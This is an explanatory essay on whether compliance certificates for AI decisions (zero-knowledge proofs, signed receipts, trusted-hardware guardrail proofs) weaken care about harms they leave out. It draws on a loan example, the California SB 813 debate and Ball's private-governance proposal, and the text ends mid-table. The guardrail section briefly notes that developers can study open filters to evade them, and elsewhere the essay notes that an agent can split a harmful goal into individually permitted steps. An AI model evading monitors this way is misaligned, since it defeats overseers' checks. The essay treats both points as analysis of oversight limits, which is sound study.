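# Do compliance certificates for AI decisions weaken care about harms they do not cover?

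## What a certificate for an AI decision proves, and what it leaves out

A compliance certificate for an AI decision is a checkable record that the decision satisfied a stated set of rules. Engineers also call these records attestations or receipts. Companies now let AI systems approve loans, pay invoices and deploy software. When someone disputes one of those decisions, the main evidence is often the company's own log. A certificate gives a regulator, a court or a trading partner evidence they can check without relying entirely on the company's word.

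The rules behind a certificate never cover everything that can go wrong. An organisation that holds a valid certificate may keep guarding against the harms its rules leave out, or it may treat the certificate as the end of its responsibility. Some people expect certificates to weaken efforts to prevent those harms, and some expect them to strengthen those efforts. Others think the effect depends on what the law lets a certificate excuse.

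For example, a bank uses an AI model to decide an application for a $12,000 loan over four years. The model approves the loan at 11.5 per cent, and the bank issues a certificate showing that four rules were met: the model was the version that the bank's risk committee had approved; its inputs included no protected attribute, such as race or sex; the interest rate was under a cap of 12 per cent; and the bank sent the applicant a written statement of reasons. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions, as distinct from the developer that built it. Each of the four rules is a *certified constraint*, a rule that the certificate shows was met.

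Suppose the application lists the borrower's monthly income as $4,200 because someone swapped two digits of the true figure, $2,400. Rent and existing debts take $1,900 a month, leaving the borrower $500 rather than the $2,300 the file showed. Loan repayments of about $313 a month take most of that $500. All four constraints still hold, so this is an *uncertified harm*, meaning one the decision can cause without breaking any certified constraint. *Care* means spending time, money or other resources to foresee, prevent, notice and repair harm, whether or not a rule requires it. Calling the employer to confirm the income would have been an example.

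A *safe harbour* is a legal rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets specified conditions. Texas has one for AI, open to organisations that substantially comply with a recognised risk-management framework and run an internal review process. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes using a deployer's file of receipts as evidence for claiming this protection, but warns that adopting the format does not by itself establish conformity with the framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A certificate's *shield* is the share of expected liability for a harm that the certificate removes. The shield depends on the law, not the cryptography, so even a flawless proof can have a shield of zero.

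### One decision at a time

Most certificates people encounter cover something larger than a single decision. A product certificate means that a sample of the product passed a test. A management-system certificate, such as one against the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001, means that an auditor found an organisation following suitable procedures. A certificate for an AI model would typically mean that the model reached some threshold on a set of test cases. Each of these certificates is based on a sample or a limited period, but is then applied to everything that happens until it expires.

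Checking each decision is different from evaluating a model once. As Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a one-time evaluation does not enforce anything when the model later operates. The bank's model might pass a fairness test in January, and a careless update might put an untested version into service in June. The bank would still have its January certificate, whereas a certificate for each loan would fail on the first June application.

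An inspector who visits a factory to complete a checklist may notice a blocked fire exit that the checklist omits. Software that verifies proofs about individual loans checks only whether each proof is valid, and it does so thousands of times a day with no person present. Most of the evidence on how certification changes behaviour comes from older kinds that rely on human auditors and occasional visits, so it applies only partly to certificates for individual decisions.

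### How a certificate is made

*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes the most demanding design, in which an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as giving answers) attaches a proof of compliance to an action before anyone carries it out. A digital signature shows who sent a message, and a log helps an investigator reconstruct events afterwards, but neither can show in advance that an action will comply with a policy.

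Whoever sets the policy first writes it as a logical predicate, a statement that is either true or false of a given action. For the loan, the statement might be that the model version equals 7, the number of protected attributes among the inputs equals 0, the rate is below 1,200 basis points (12 per cent), and the flag for "reasons sent" equals 1.

A compiler then turns the predicate into arithmetic. Gabbay's convention is that zero stands for true and any positive number for false. An equality between two quantities becomes the square of their difference, which is zero only when they match. "And" becomes addition and "or" becomes multiplication. A range check, such as the one on the rate, comes out as 0 if the number is in range and 1 if it is not. With version 7, no protected attributes, a rate of 1,150 and reasons sent, the loan gives

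(7 − 7)² + (0 − 0)² + 0 + (1 − 1)² = 0,

so the policy holds. Had the bank run version 5 by mistake, the first term would have been 4 and so would the total. No term can be negative, which means that a wide margin on one rule can never offset a breach of another. A rule that applies to every entry in a table ("every fee is below the limit") becomes a sum over the entries, and is zero only if each entry passes.

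The compiler produces polynomials, which are built from sums and products, because modern cryptography is good at proving things about them. A prover can send a verifier a short proof that a polynomial equation holds, and the verifier can check it without redoing the computation. In the *zero-knowledge* version, the verifier learns nothing about the private data except that the claim is true. The bank could show the regulator that the loan met the policy without handing over the applicant's file.

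Gabbay's certificate has six fields: an identifier for the policy and the compiler version, the proposed action, the public data needed for the check, the approved key for verifying proofs, a fingerprint of the proof system's settings, and the proof itself. What the proof establishes is

∃w. R(pub, w) = 0,

where R is the compiled rule for this policy and this action, *pub* is the public data and *w* is the private data. In plain words, there is some private data which, put together with the public data, makes the compiled rule come out at zero. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails. In the loan example the payments system would refuse to release the $12,000.

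A decision that follows the rules still fails the check if it comes without evidence of compliance, and the scheme treats it the same as a breach. Gabbay illustrates this with a table of powers in which each entry must point to the simpler entry it came from, so 2² = 4 must point to 2¹ = 2, which must point to 2⁰ = 1. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails, even though the claim is correct, because the earlier steps are missing.

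A valid proof connects the rule to the data that the prover supplied. Nothing in the formula connects those data to the borrower's payslip, so the swapped digits go undetected. Gabbay writes that a certificate also does not prove "that the policy was wisely chosen", that the compiler has no bugs, or that anyone governed the proof system's settings properly. Gabbay calls the largest of these problems the *specification gap*, the difference between the rule that a machine checks and the legal, ethical or safety aim that the rule stands for, and says it "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone".

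The design is still a proposal. The mathematics is in place, but work continues on a scheme that existing proof systems can run efficiently. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) describes a working demonstration of a narrower, related scheme, a zero-knowledge proof that an agent's specific request satisfies an access policy. The prototype leaves out the part of the model that would tie the proof to the circumstances of the request. The paper also distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a request was permissible, and evidence of what the agent then did. This distinction matters for any certificate, because the bank can hold a valid proof that a loan at 11.5 per cent complies while its billing software charges 15.5 per cent.

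### Receipts, attested facts and trusted hardware

Other designs give up some of this mathematical assurance and are easier to build. The simplest is the signed receipt, which records what a system decided and lets others detect later tampering. Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026) drafts a format in which a digitally signed receipt holds the identity of the decision maker, the tool or resource at issue, the result of the policy check and a time. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) also requires the name of the person on whose behalf the agent acted, any human approval, and what happened when the action ran. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) comes much closer to a proof of compliance than a bare record does. It binds each action to the exact version of the policy applied to it, so an outsider can replay the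 action against that version and check whether the verdict is the same.

*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) specifies a field listing the policies applied to a request, but a receipt will verify even if that list is empty. The issuer also chooses the timestamp and can leave an awkward decision out of the sequence, and nothing in the format would reveal the omission. The draft therefore disclaims any assertion that a decision was "correct, safe, lawful, or free of model error".

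Gomes Marques's compliance receipts, an overlay on Farley's format, deal with some of this. Each receipt carries a fingerprint of the one before it, and an outside service must confirm the time, so an insider who deletes or rewrites a record risks leaving a visible break in the chain. The chain can then establish that certain data passed through a certain agent at a certain time. The May 2026 version of the draft also provides a value, "observation", for actions that were not evaluated under any policy. That label is accurate, and certainly better than "allow", but it means that a document titled "compliance receipt" can record an action that was never checked against a policy.

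In the loan example, a receipt could establish that the bank's system signed a statement reading "allowed under lending policy 7", but not that the interest rate was under the cap. To confirm the rate, the reader must take the bank's word or check it against the underlying file.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes a different approach, which addresses false inputs directly. It draws on how institutions already control doctors and financial officers. Before a pharmacist hands over a controlled drug, the system requires a verified patient record, a drug-interaction check and a valid licence, each from an independent source. The pharmacist does not examine the doctor's reasoning. In the computational version, an agent must declare a high-stakes action to a gatekeeper before taking it. The gatekeeper issues a one-time identifier and a list of required facts, and the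 agent collects signed statements of those facts from independent services. Each statement carries the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse an old statement or one from another case. The gatekeeper then verifies the signatures and applies a fixed policy to the facts, refusing by default.

If the bank's policy had required a signed income figure from the borrower's payroll provider, the swapped digits would probably have been caught. In that respect the approach does better than a proof over whatever data the bank supplies, though the two can work together. But it shifts the trust to the payroll provider. As Salfeld-Nebgen writes, the gatekeeper verifies that a source signed a statement, "not that the attested fact is true of the world". The model also doesn't establish whether the policy expresses the right rule.

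The last family relies on *trusted execution environments*, isolated areas of a processor where a program runs out of reach of the machine's owner. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement of what it loaded. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) explains that this statement does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards, and that a further step, proof of execution, is needed to tie a particular input and output to a completed run.

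Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a working version for chatbots. Their system runs a *guardrail*, a filter that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, inside the trusted area and produces a signed proof that the filter ran for a given response. They tried altering the filter's code, the proof and the response, and verification detected every attempt. Responses took about a third longer on average, and the rented machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as the ordinary one used for comparison.

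The same paper reports that one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe content in a public set of chat messages. The system would therefore have produced genuine certificates for many of the items the filter missed. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source filter to learn how to evade it. Jin and colleagues conclude that their proof of checking "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety".

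*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype for regulators who want to watch a system before its release. The prototype records in trusted hardware every action an agent attempts and whether a monitor allowed it. The monitor uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law. This allows a certificate to cover a wider range of rules, since few statutes reduce to equalities and range checks. However, the hardware certifies only that the model gave a verdict, and the verdict may be wrong.

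Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs also require trust in different things. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026), a design for bank supervision, describes the tradeoff. Trusted hardware runs at close to normal speed, but everyone must rely on the chip maker, and researchers have broken such hardware before. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead, but takes far more computing and engineering.

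Some of the technology underlying these certificates is already in use. Cloud companies sell trusted execution environments as a standard product, and phones use them to protect fingerprints and keys. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use and found that fifteen have commercial technology behind them in production. That rating covers the underlying technology, not a finished system of oversight, and Ansari adds that it holds only where the deployer cooperates and the user has modest capabilities. The certificates themselves are less advanced. Salfeld-Nebgen's gatekeeper is a proof of concept, and the systems of Jin and Duddu and their colleagues are research prototypes. Receipts are probably the closest to ordinary business use, since Chueayen's draft keeps one field for issuers that already produce them. But the drafts by Chueayen,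 Farley and Gomes Marques are Internet-Drafts, which are working papers rather than standards and lapse after six months unless renewed.

### Four kinds of uncertified harm

The loan can go wrong in several ways even if its certificate is valid, and preventing them would take different measures. Uncertified harms can be grouped into four kinds: harms that no rule specifies, harms that a rule specifies badly, harms visible only in aggregate, and harms that arise after the decision.

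An unaffordable loan is a harm of the *never specified* kind, because none of the bank's four rules covers whether the borrower can live on what remains after the repayments. Perhaps nobody thought of it, or perhaps somebody did but found it hard to write as a rule, since affordability depends on dependants, health and job security. Some omissions are larger than a missing rule, because in Salfeld-Nebgen's model the organisation itself decides which actions are risky enough to need attested facts, and any other action goes ahead without them.

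A harm is *specified badly* when a rule meant to prevent it misses that aim. The bank certifies that its model used no protected attribute. That rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but a model that never receives an applicant's race may still receive a postcode that predicts it. Marra and colleagues describe the general problem with a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Because both require the same response, the system may learn to treat pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test of stopping. If engineers then reuse its concepts in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights, pedestrians are in danger. The specification gap is widest in cases like these, because the certificate appears to cover the harm that occurs.

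A harm caused by the wrong income figure can be of either kind. If no rule concerns income, nobody specified the harm. If a rule requires income of at least three times the monthly repayment, the bank specified the harm badly, because the rule tests the number in the file, while the bank's aim concerns the money in the borrower's account. A careful reader of the certificate might notice that there is no rule about income, but a bad rule is harder to spot because the certificate shows that the decision passed an income check.

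Some harms are visible only in aggregate. A single loan at 11.5 per cent does not show whether women with the same finances usually pay 9.5 per cent or 13.5. Ten thousand valid certificates do not show this either, because each one establishes only that its own loan met the four rules. A pattern across loans has to be proved separately. Uddin and colleagues did this using 32,768 real American mortgage applications from 2022. They divided the applications into 32 batches, proved the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes in each batch, and combined the results. The combined figure came within 0.0029 of the true value in the data they had set aside for testing.

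That does extend what certificates can cover, but it has the same weaknesses at a higher level. Someone must choose the groups, the measure and the size of gap to tolerate. A bank could pick a batch that makes it look good, so the design draws the sample using a value the bank should not control. The demonstration, however, used a fixed, published value. During the work, the team also found that a placeholder code mixed in with the genuine values had distorted the fairness figure. The team built two of the nine supervisory controls it mapped out.

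Aggregate harm can fall on a single person. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate. A lender could give one borrower five small certified loans in a month, leaving that person with a total debt that no responsible lender would have approved as a single loan. Chueayen points out a further weakness of receipts, which is that anyone looking for a pattern in them sees only the decisions for which the issuer chose to produce one.

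Finally, some harms arise *after the decision*. The earliest can arise between the check and the act, if a licence lapses or a new debt appears on the borrower's file. Salfeld-Nebgen limits this risk by making attested facts expire, which shortens the gap but doesn't eliminate it. Most later harms take much longer to appear. The borrower may lose a job in the seventh month, or the bank may sell the debt to a collector who calls at midnight. A model that was sound when the committee approved it may also get steadily worse as the economy changes, while every loan it grants still carries a valid certificate naming the approved version. The bank will learn of these harms only if someone keeps monitoring the loans after they are paid out, and none of the four certified constraints requires this.

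## The case that certificates weaken care

A bank may call employers or monitor its loans when no rule requires it, partly because a borrower might sue. Some critics expect banks to stop taking much of this care if a certificate removes the risk of a lawsuit.

Critics made this case most fully against a California bill, SB 813. The March 2025 version would have let private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have blocked any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The main critique is the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that April. The bill became law in September 2026, though liability protection does not appear in the digest of the final version in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

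### The committee's argument

Under ordinary California law, people are responsible for injuries they cause to others through a lack of reasonable care. The committee thinks that the risk of being held responsible leads companies to plan, test and keep watch, and that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning and acting".

In its main example, a developer gets self-driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of vehicles. The fleet company notices serious safety problems with the software but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not hold either company liable. The bill's only penalty is that the certifier could lose its designation. Yet the certifier may have examined the software competently, and it had no way to examine how the fleet company would respond to a fault it found later.

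The committee also expected certified developers to do only what the certifier required, because they would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more. It called this a "check-the-box" approach and contrasted it with SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard by requiring developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards. The committee thought SB 813 set an upper limit instead, because it asked developers to "do just enough to achieve and maintain certification".

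Certifiers would also have a reason to be lenient. When several compete for clients, a company can choose whichever requires the least, and the committee feared a race to the bottom. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (2025), AI policy researcher Anton Leicht compares the proposed certifiers to credit-rating agencies. Those agencies gave good ratings to very risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis and faced serious scrutiny only after the crash.

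The committee objected to the immunity, not to certification itself. It called independent evaluation "a strong policy aim" and suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward for seeking it.

### The incentive not to look

The committee says deployers would be "incentivized not to examine the potential dangers of a certified model or application". The defence fails only if the claimant proves intentional misconduct, which requires evidence of what the company knew. An internal investigation produces such evidence, including test results, emails and minutes. So a deployer that investigates pays for the investigation and may also create documents that will be used against it. Ordinary negligence law gives deployers a reason to investigate, because failing to do so can itself be careless.

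This claim is in tension with the fleet example, in which the operator knew about the faults and kept its immunity. If knowledge doesn't forfeit the defence, a deployer gains nothing by staying ignorant, though it also gains little by looking. If knowledge can forfeit the defence, a deployer has a reason to stay ignorant, but the fleet operator's immunity is less secure than the committee suggests. The claim and the example can be reconciled if deployers are unsure when a court would hold knowledge against them, because a cautious lawyer would then advise against creating the documents. How courts treat knowledge is a separate legal question, but the incentive to stay ignorant requires only some chance that knowledge will count against the company.

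### Four premises

The critics' argument can be set out as four premises:

1. The certificate lowers the deployer's expected liability.
2. Deployers take care largely because of liability.
3. The certified constraints miss serious harms.
4. Nothing else, such as a regulator or the fear of losing customers, fills the gap.

If all four are true, certified deployers will take less care over uncertified harms. But the reduction in liability has to extend to those harms. A certificate that protected the bank only against complaints about its interest rate would leave it just as liable for the wrong income figure. California's proposed defence was broad enough, since it applied to any injury or property damage, whether or not the certifier had considered the hazard.

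Some simple arithmetic shows how the premises work together. A deployer that looks only at its own costs will take a precaution when

c < (1 − s) × p × L + r,

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, *s* is the certificate's shield as a fraction, *p* is the amount by which the precaution lowers the chance of harm, *L* is the liability if the harm occurs, and *r* is everything else the deployer gains from the precaution.

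Suppose a call to an applicant's employer costs the bank $15 and prevents an unaffordable loan in one application out of 200. If each such loan would cost the bank $9,000 in court, the call saves $45 in expected liability, so the bank makes it. With a shield of 0.8, the saving falls to $9, which is less than the cost of the call, so the bank stops calling. But borrowers may also fail to repay loans they can't afford. If the calls save another $10 per application in bad debts, the total saving is $19 and the bank keeps calling.

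That last step assumes that nothing else fills the gap, which is more plausible for some harms than for others. A lender shares the loss when it approves a loan that the borrower can't afford. If the digits had been swapped the other way and the bank had refused someone who could easily afford the loan, it would have lost only the profit on one customer. A pedestrian is in an even worse position, because they have no dealings with the fleet operator.

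### Who relies on what

Much of the support for the premise that certificates lower liability comes from lawyers and designers who favour them. In April 2025 the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to build certification under SB 813 into their "legal defense planning, risk management protocols and insurance structuring". *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable licence for each deployment and describes it as "non-repudiable proof of due diligence and compliance". A supporting file would help courts decide whether anyone had failed to take reasonable care. Courts might not give either kind of certificate that much weight, but deployers who expect them to will plan on that basis.

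The Consumer Attorneys of California, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, relied on this premise and on the one about missed harms. In their letter to the committee, they pointed out that a company can already argue in court that it fulfilled its duty of care by meeting good industry standards. An automatic defence therefore matters most when the certifier's standards were inadequate, which is when the certificate deserves the least weight. These lawyers have an obvious interest in keeping such lawsuits possible, and their main concern was compensation for victims, but their point about inadequate standards is a good one.

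A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity relied more on the premise that liability produces care. Companies make products safe "in part" to reduce their liability, the coalition wrote, and with immunity they have "less business reason to ensure the safety of their products". "In part" is a more modest claim than "largely", and easier to defend. The coalition's example was a certified armed drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The developer would escape liability even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate and the attorney general had moved against the certifier. The coalition was arguing that the bill's own backstops were too weak to make up for the loss of liability. It preferred ordinary mandatory regulation, which it presumably thought would be strong enough.

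Leicht doubts that liability restrains the developers of the most advanced models. Some of them believe that their technology is about to transform the world, and people who expect that may not worry much about a long lawsuit. If he is right, immunity would reduce care at those companies only slightly, because liability was adding little. His doubt is less plausible for a bank or a fleet operator. Leicht does support the premise about backstops, since he fears that governments that leave oversight to private bodies will lose the ability to step in.

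The committee used all four premises. It wrote about missed harms that "No certification process can anticipate all potential risks" of complex systems in open-ended environments. Gabbay, who designs certificates and does not object to them, concedes the same point by acknowledging the specification gap.

### Checkbox ethics

Scholars of AI ethics have long had a similar worry about checklists and audits. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework that itself uses a checklist, reports the criticism that no fixed set of questions can replace ethical judgement, because what matters depends on the setting. A surveillance camera in a school calls for different measures from one in a prison. The framework also warns that people may think completing a checklist is enough to meet the ethical requirement.

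*Audit washing* is the usual term for when an audit makes an inadequate system look credible. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes powerful organisations using audits to create an impression of accountability. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) points out that this can happen without anyone breaking the rules. It cites research on New York City's Local Law 144, which requires audits of AI hiring systems. An audit might satisfy this law while assessing bias incompletely.

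Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, looked at 12 tools that tell organisations how the EU's AI law applies to their systems. The tools covered the law's risk categories fairly consistently, but were less consistent on data governance, robustness, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. Tao and colleagues conclude that relying on the tools "may foster a false sense of compliance". However, they studied the tools and their reports rather than users, so they inferred the effect on users' beliefs.

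If the inference is right, a false sense of compliance can reduce care even when a certificate gives no legal protection. A bank that wrongly thinks its certificate covers affordability would stop checking incomes even though it remains fully liable. The ethics scholars can therefore drop the premise about lower liability and rely almost entirely on the one about missed harms.

AI researchers sometimes fill in responsible-research checklists carelessly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined the checklists submitted with papers for EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. Researchers tended to treat the question about risks as optional or to answer it superficially, in some cases simply restating that the work had no risks. Compliance was worst on the data ethics question. These findings don't show that the checklist made researchers careless,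 since they might have given no thought to risks without it. Research on compliance programmes inside companies is more directly relevant.

### A model of stopping at the minimum

Burnat and Davidson (2026) formally model the worry about minimum standards in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. In their model, a vendor selling an AI system to a deployer chooses how auditable to make it and how much to spend on preventing harm. The deployer will buy only if auditability reaches a required level, which could be a certification standard. The vendor meets that level exactly, because exceeding it costs money and makes penalties more likely. It spends on prevention only as much as the expected penalties justify.

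The deployer could make penalties more likely by monitoring the system, but monitoring is worth paying for only if the evidence helps the deployer obtain compensation or threaten to leave. When switching to another vendor is expensive, the deployer monitors less, and the vendor then spends less on prevention. Burnat and Davidson call the result *proxy compliance*, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

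In the paper's worked example, a system with no safeguards causes harm with probability 0.6, and the best outcome for society is to remove the risk completely. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the probability of harm is 0.37. Lower switching costs reduce it to 0.27, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

The model shows how full compliance can coexist with poor prevention, and why nothing else may make up for the poor prevention. It doesn't show a certificate reducing care. The required auditability makes harm easier to detect, and the shortfall comes from weak enforcement. Another of the model's results supports the critics more directly. Liability tied to the harm itself still encourages prevention when checks are weak. California's proposed defence would have removed that kind of liability too, since it applied to every injury claim short of intentional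 misconduct.

### What certificates for single decisions might add

The committee was discussing certified models and applications. If a law extended the same defence to certificates for individual decisions, the bank would have a defence document for every loan. A borrower can still argue that a certified model handled their loan application badly, but a loan certificate would cover the decision in dispute.

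The documents would also take almost no work to produce. *Agile V* (2026) describes an AI-assisted engineering process that generated six types of audit document as a by-product. It estimates that such documents traditionally take three to five days per project. These were engineering projects, but automatic records of loans should take even less work. Harms may be missed as a result, because a person who spends three days putting together an audit file may notice something wrong. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that trust should rest on a certificate made at the moment of decision, and not only on an audit put together afterwards. A critic could reply that someone might have noticed the harm during the later audit.

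A decision can also be certified without anyone having considered the case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) examines what evidence would settle whether an agent follows a given policy, and finds that rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information", still cannot be checked this way. A human reader would be most useful for those rules. The record may also be incomplete. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), citing work by Zhao and colleagues, notes that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing was left out.

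The incentive not to look therefore carries over well to AI decisions, and may be stronger there. The fleet operator noticed the faults and would have had to ignore them, whereas a bank that issues thousands of automatic loans will notice very little unless it pays someone to look.

The argument that immunity removes the reason for care applies to these certificates only if a law protects their holders from liability. The argument that companies will do only the minimum applies in part. The committee feared that certified companies would stop reassessing their systems. A certificate for each loan requires a new check every time, but each check covers only the same four rules, so the bank could still neglect affordability for years.

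The race to the bottom among certifiers changes the most when a program verifies the proofs, because the program has no clients and cannot relax its standards to win business. Any leniency would have to come from whoever writes the policy, which in the loan example is the bank itself. If the bank could leave out the difficult rule, it would not need to look for a lenient certifier.

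## The case that certificates raise care

Defenders of certification doubt that fear of lawsuits currently makes AI companies much more careful, so they question the critics' comparison of certified companies with ones that take care for that reason. The law on AI harms is unsettled, many victims cannot prove what went wrong, and companies that spend heavily on safety have trouble convincing customers that they do. Defenders think a certificate can give careless companies a clear standard and a reason to meet it.

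### Ball's bargain

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme for developers of the most capable AI models. A government commission would license private bodies to publish safety and security standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met a heightened standard of care would receive a safe harbour from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful injury or damage) when other people misused its models. If a fraudster used a certified model to write scam emails, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

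Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, although the fraud would have been impossible without it. Courts usually ask whether a company could reasonably have foreseen a harm, but Ball thinks this test would put no useful limit on the liability of a company that sells intelligence, since intelligence plays a part in everything people do.

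The protection is narrower than the one in the March 2025 version of SB 813. Developers would still face claims under civil rights, consumer protection and environmental statutes. They would also remain liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped an internal test and defrauded strangers. A developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose the protection, whereas SB 813 made an exception only for intentional misconduct. Ball leaves self-driving cars out of the framework, but a company that behaved like the committee's fleet operator would probably lose the protection.

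Ball would also accept weaker protection. It could stop above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or become a *rebuttable presumption*, under which a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care until the claimant showed otherwise. Ball expects some companies would then decline to join.

The commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. This would end the protection of every company the certifier covered, so careful companies would have a reason to avoid sharing a certifier with careless ones. The threat is less convincing if one certifier grows very large, because the commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

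None of this protects a deployer such as the bank, and shielding the bank as well would require other arguments. Ball thinks tort law has a positive role in AI, "especially at the deployment, or use, layer", so the bank would remain liable for its loans even if its model came from a certified developer. The bargain might therefore make the model safer without weakening the bank's reasons to call employers.

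### Competing regulators

Ball draws on Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Their *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes a system in which government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, who compete to sell their services to AI companies. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*, Hadfield gives an acceptable accident rate for autonomous vehicles as an example of such an outcome. The original design required companies to buy these services. Liability protection came later, to attract customers while the market is still small.

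Judging regulators by outcomes gives them a reason to look for hazards that their rules omit. If a government counts the people injured by certified vehicles, for example, an injury counts against the certifier whether or not its rules covered the cause.

Andrew Freedman co-founded Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his framework. In the same interview, Freedman says that detailed government rules tend to become a minimum standard, which companies leave to a compliance department while the rest of the business carries on as before. But the bank's four constraints are fixed rules too. Certificates for single decisions would have the benefit of Hadfield's approach only if someone also tracked how the certified loans turned out and judged the rules by the results.

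Hadfield also responds to the comparison with credit-rating agencies. She says government required companies to obtain ratings but protected the agencies from liability for them and did not oversee how well the agencies did their job. A licensed certifier, by contrast, would have to keep demonstrating results. Freedman adds that government should check whether a certifier could afford to turn companies away, because one that would go bankrupt unless it approved four out of five AI labs would find a way to approve them.

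The two also expect a race to the top, in which certifiers compete to show better safety results. In the 2020 paper, however, regulators do not compete on how far they achieve public goals. Government sets the target, so a race to the top depends on whether it is willing to raise that target when one certifier does better. Outcomes are also hard to count when harms are new, rare or slow to appear. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a February 2026 workshop, acknowledges that current evaluations tend to test for harms people already know how to measure.

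### Drawing in companies that do little

Careful companies may get little reward. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares AI to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so they discount every seller's claims and good sellers cannot charge more. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

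An independent certificate could let buyers see the difference. In the earlier formula for when a deployer takes a precaution, this would increase *r*, the gain from the precaution apart from avoiding liability. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for protecting customer data, which spread because corporate buyers began to require it from suppliers. Insurers can apply similar pressure. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who made improvements, such as new roofs, to get better rates as premiums rose.

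The main difficulty is that a certificate rewards only the care it measures. Suppose one bank checks nothing and another already calls employers, and both obtain a certificate for the same four rules, which don't cover those calls. The first bank has improved, but the second gets no credit for its calls and may drop them if customers treat the two certificates as equal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe this danger as the floor becoming a ceiling. They propose tiered certificates, with higher tiers for companies that can show good results for the people their systems affect. None of the ten AI governance schemes they reviewed requires such evidence.

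Some field studies find better safety records at certified sites, but that may be because careful companies are the most likely to seek certificates. A liability shield could attract careless companies, but the stronger the shield, the less reason they have, once certified, to guard against harms the certificate does not cover.

### Uncertain law

Fathom's original proposal offered certified companies an *affirmative defence*, which defeats an otherwise valid claim if the defendant proves it. The defence covered personal injury and property damage in general, not only harm caused by others' misuse, with exceptions for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. Fathom says the resulting legal certainty "promotes heightened care", but cites no evidence for this.

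Economic theory offers some support. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in the 1980s that an uncertain legal standard can lead companies to take too little care, because they have some chance of escaping liability whatever they do. It can also lead them to take too much, because each extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will find them careless.

The loan example can show both effects. Suppose without any check on income, one loan in 100 is unaffordable and does $9,000 of harm, an average of $90 per application. A $15 call to the employer halves this to $45. Also reading the applicant's bank statements raises the bank's spending to $35 and lowers the expected harm to $36. The call alone is best for society because its cost and the remaining harm total $60, compared with $90 for no check and $71 for both. The last three columns show what the bank itself expects to pay, including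 the cost of the checks.

| Check on income | Expected harm | Clear duty to call | Somewhat uncertain duty | Erratic courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $90 | $90 | $90 | $18 |
| Call | $45 | $15 | $42 | $21.75 |
| Call and bank statements | $36 | $35 | $38.60 | $38.60 |

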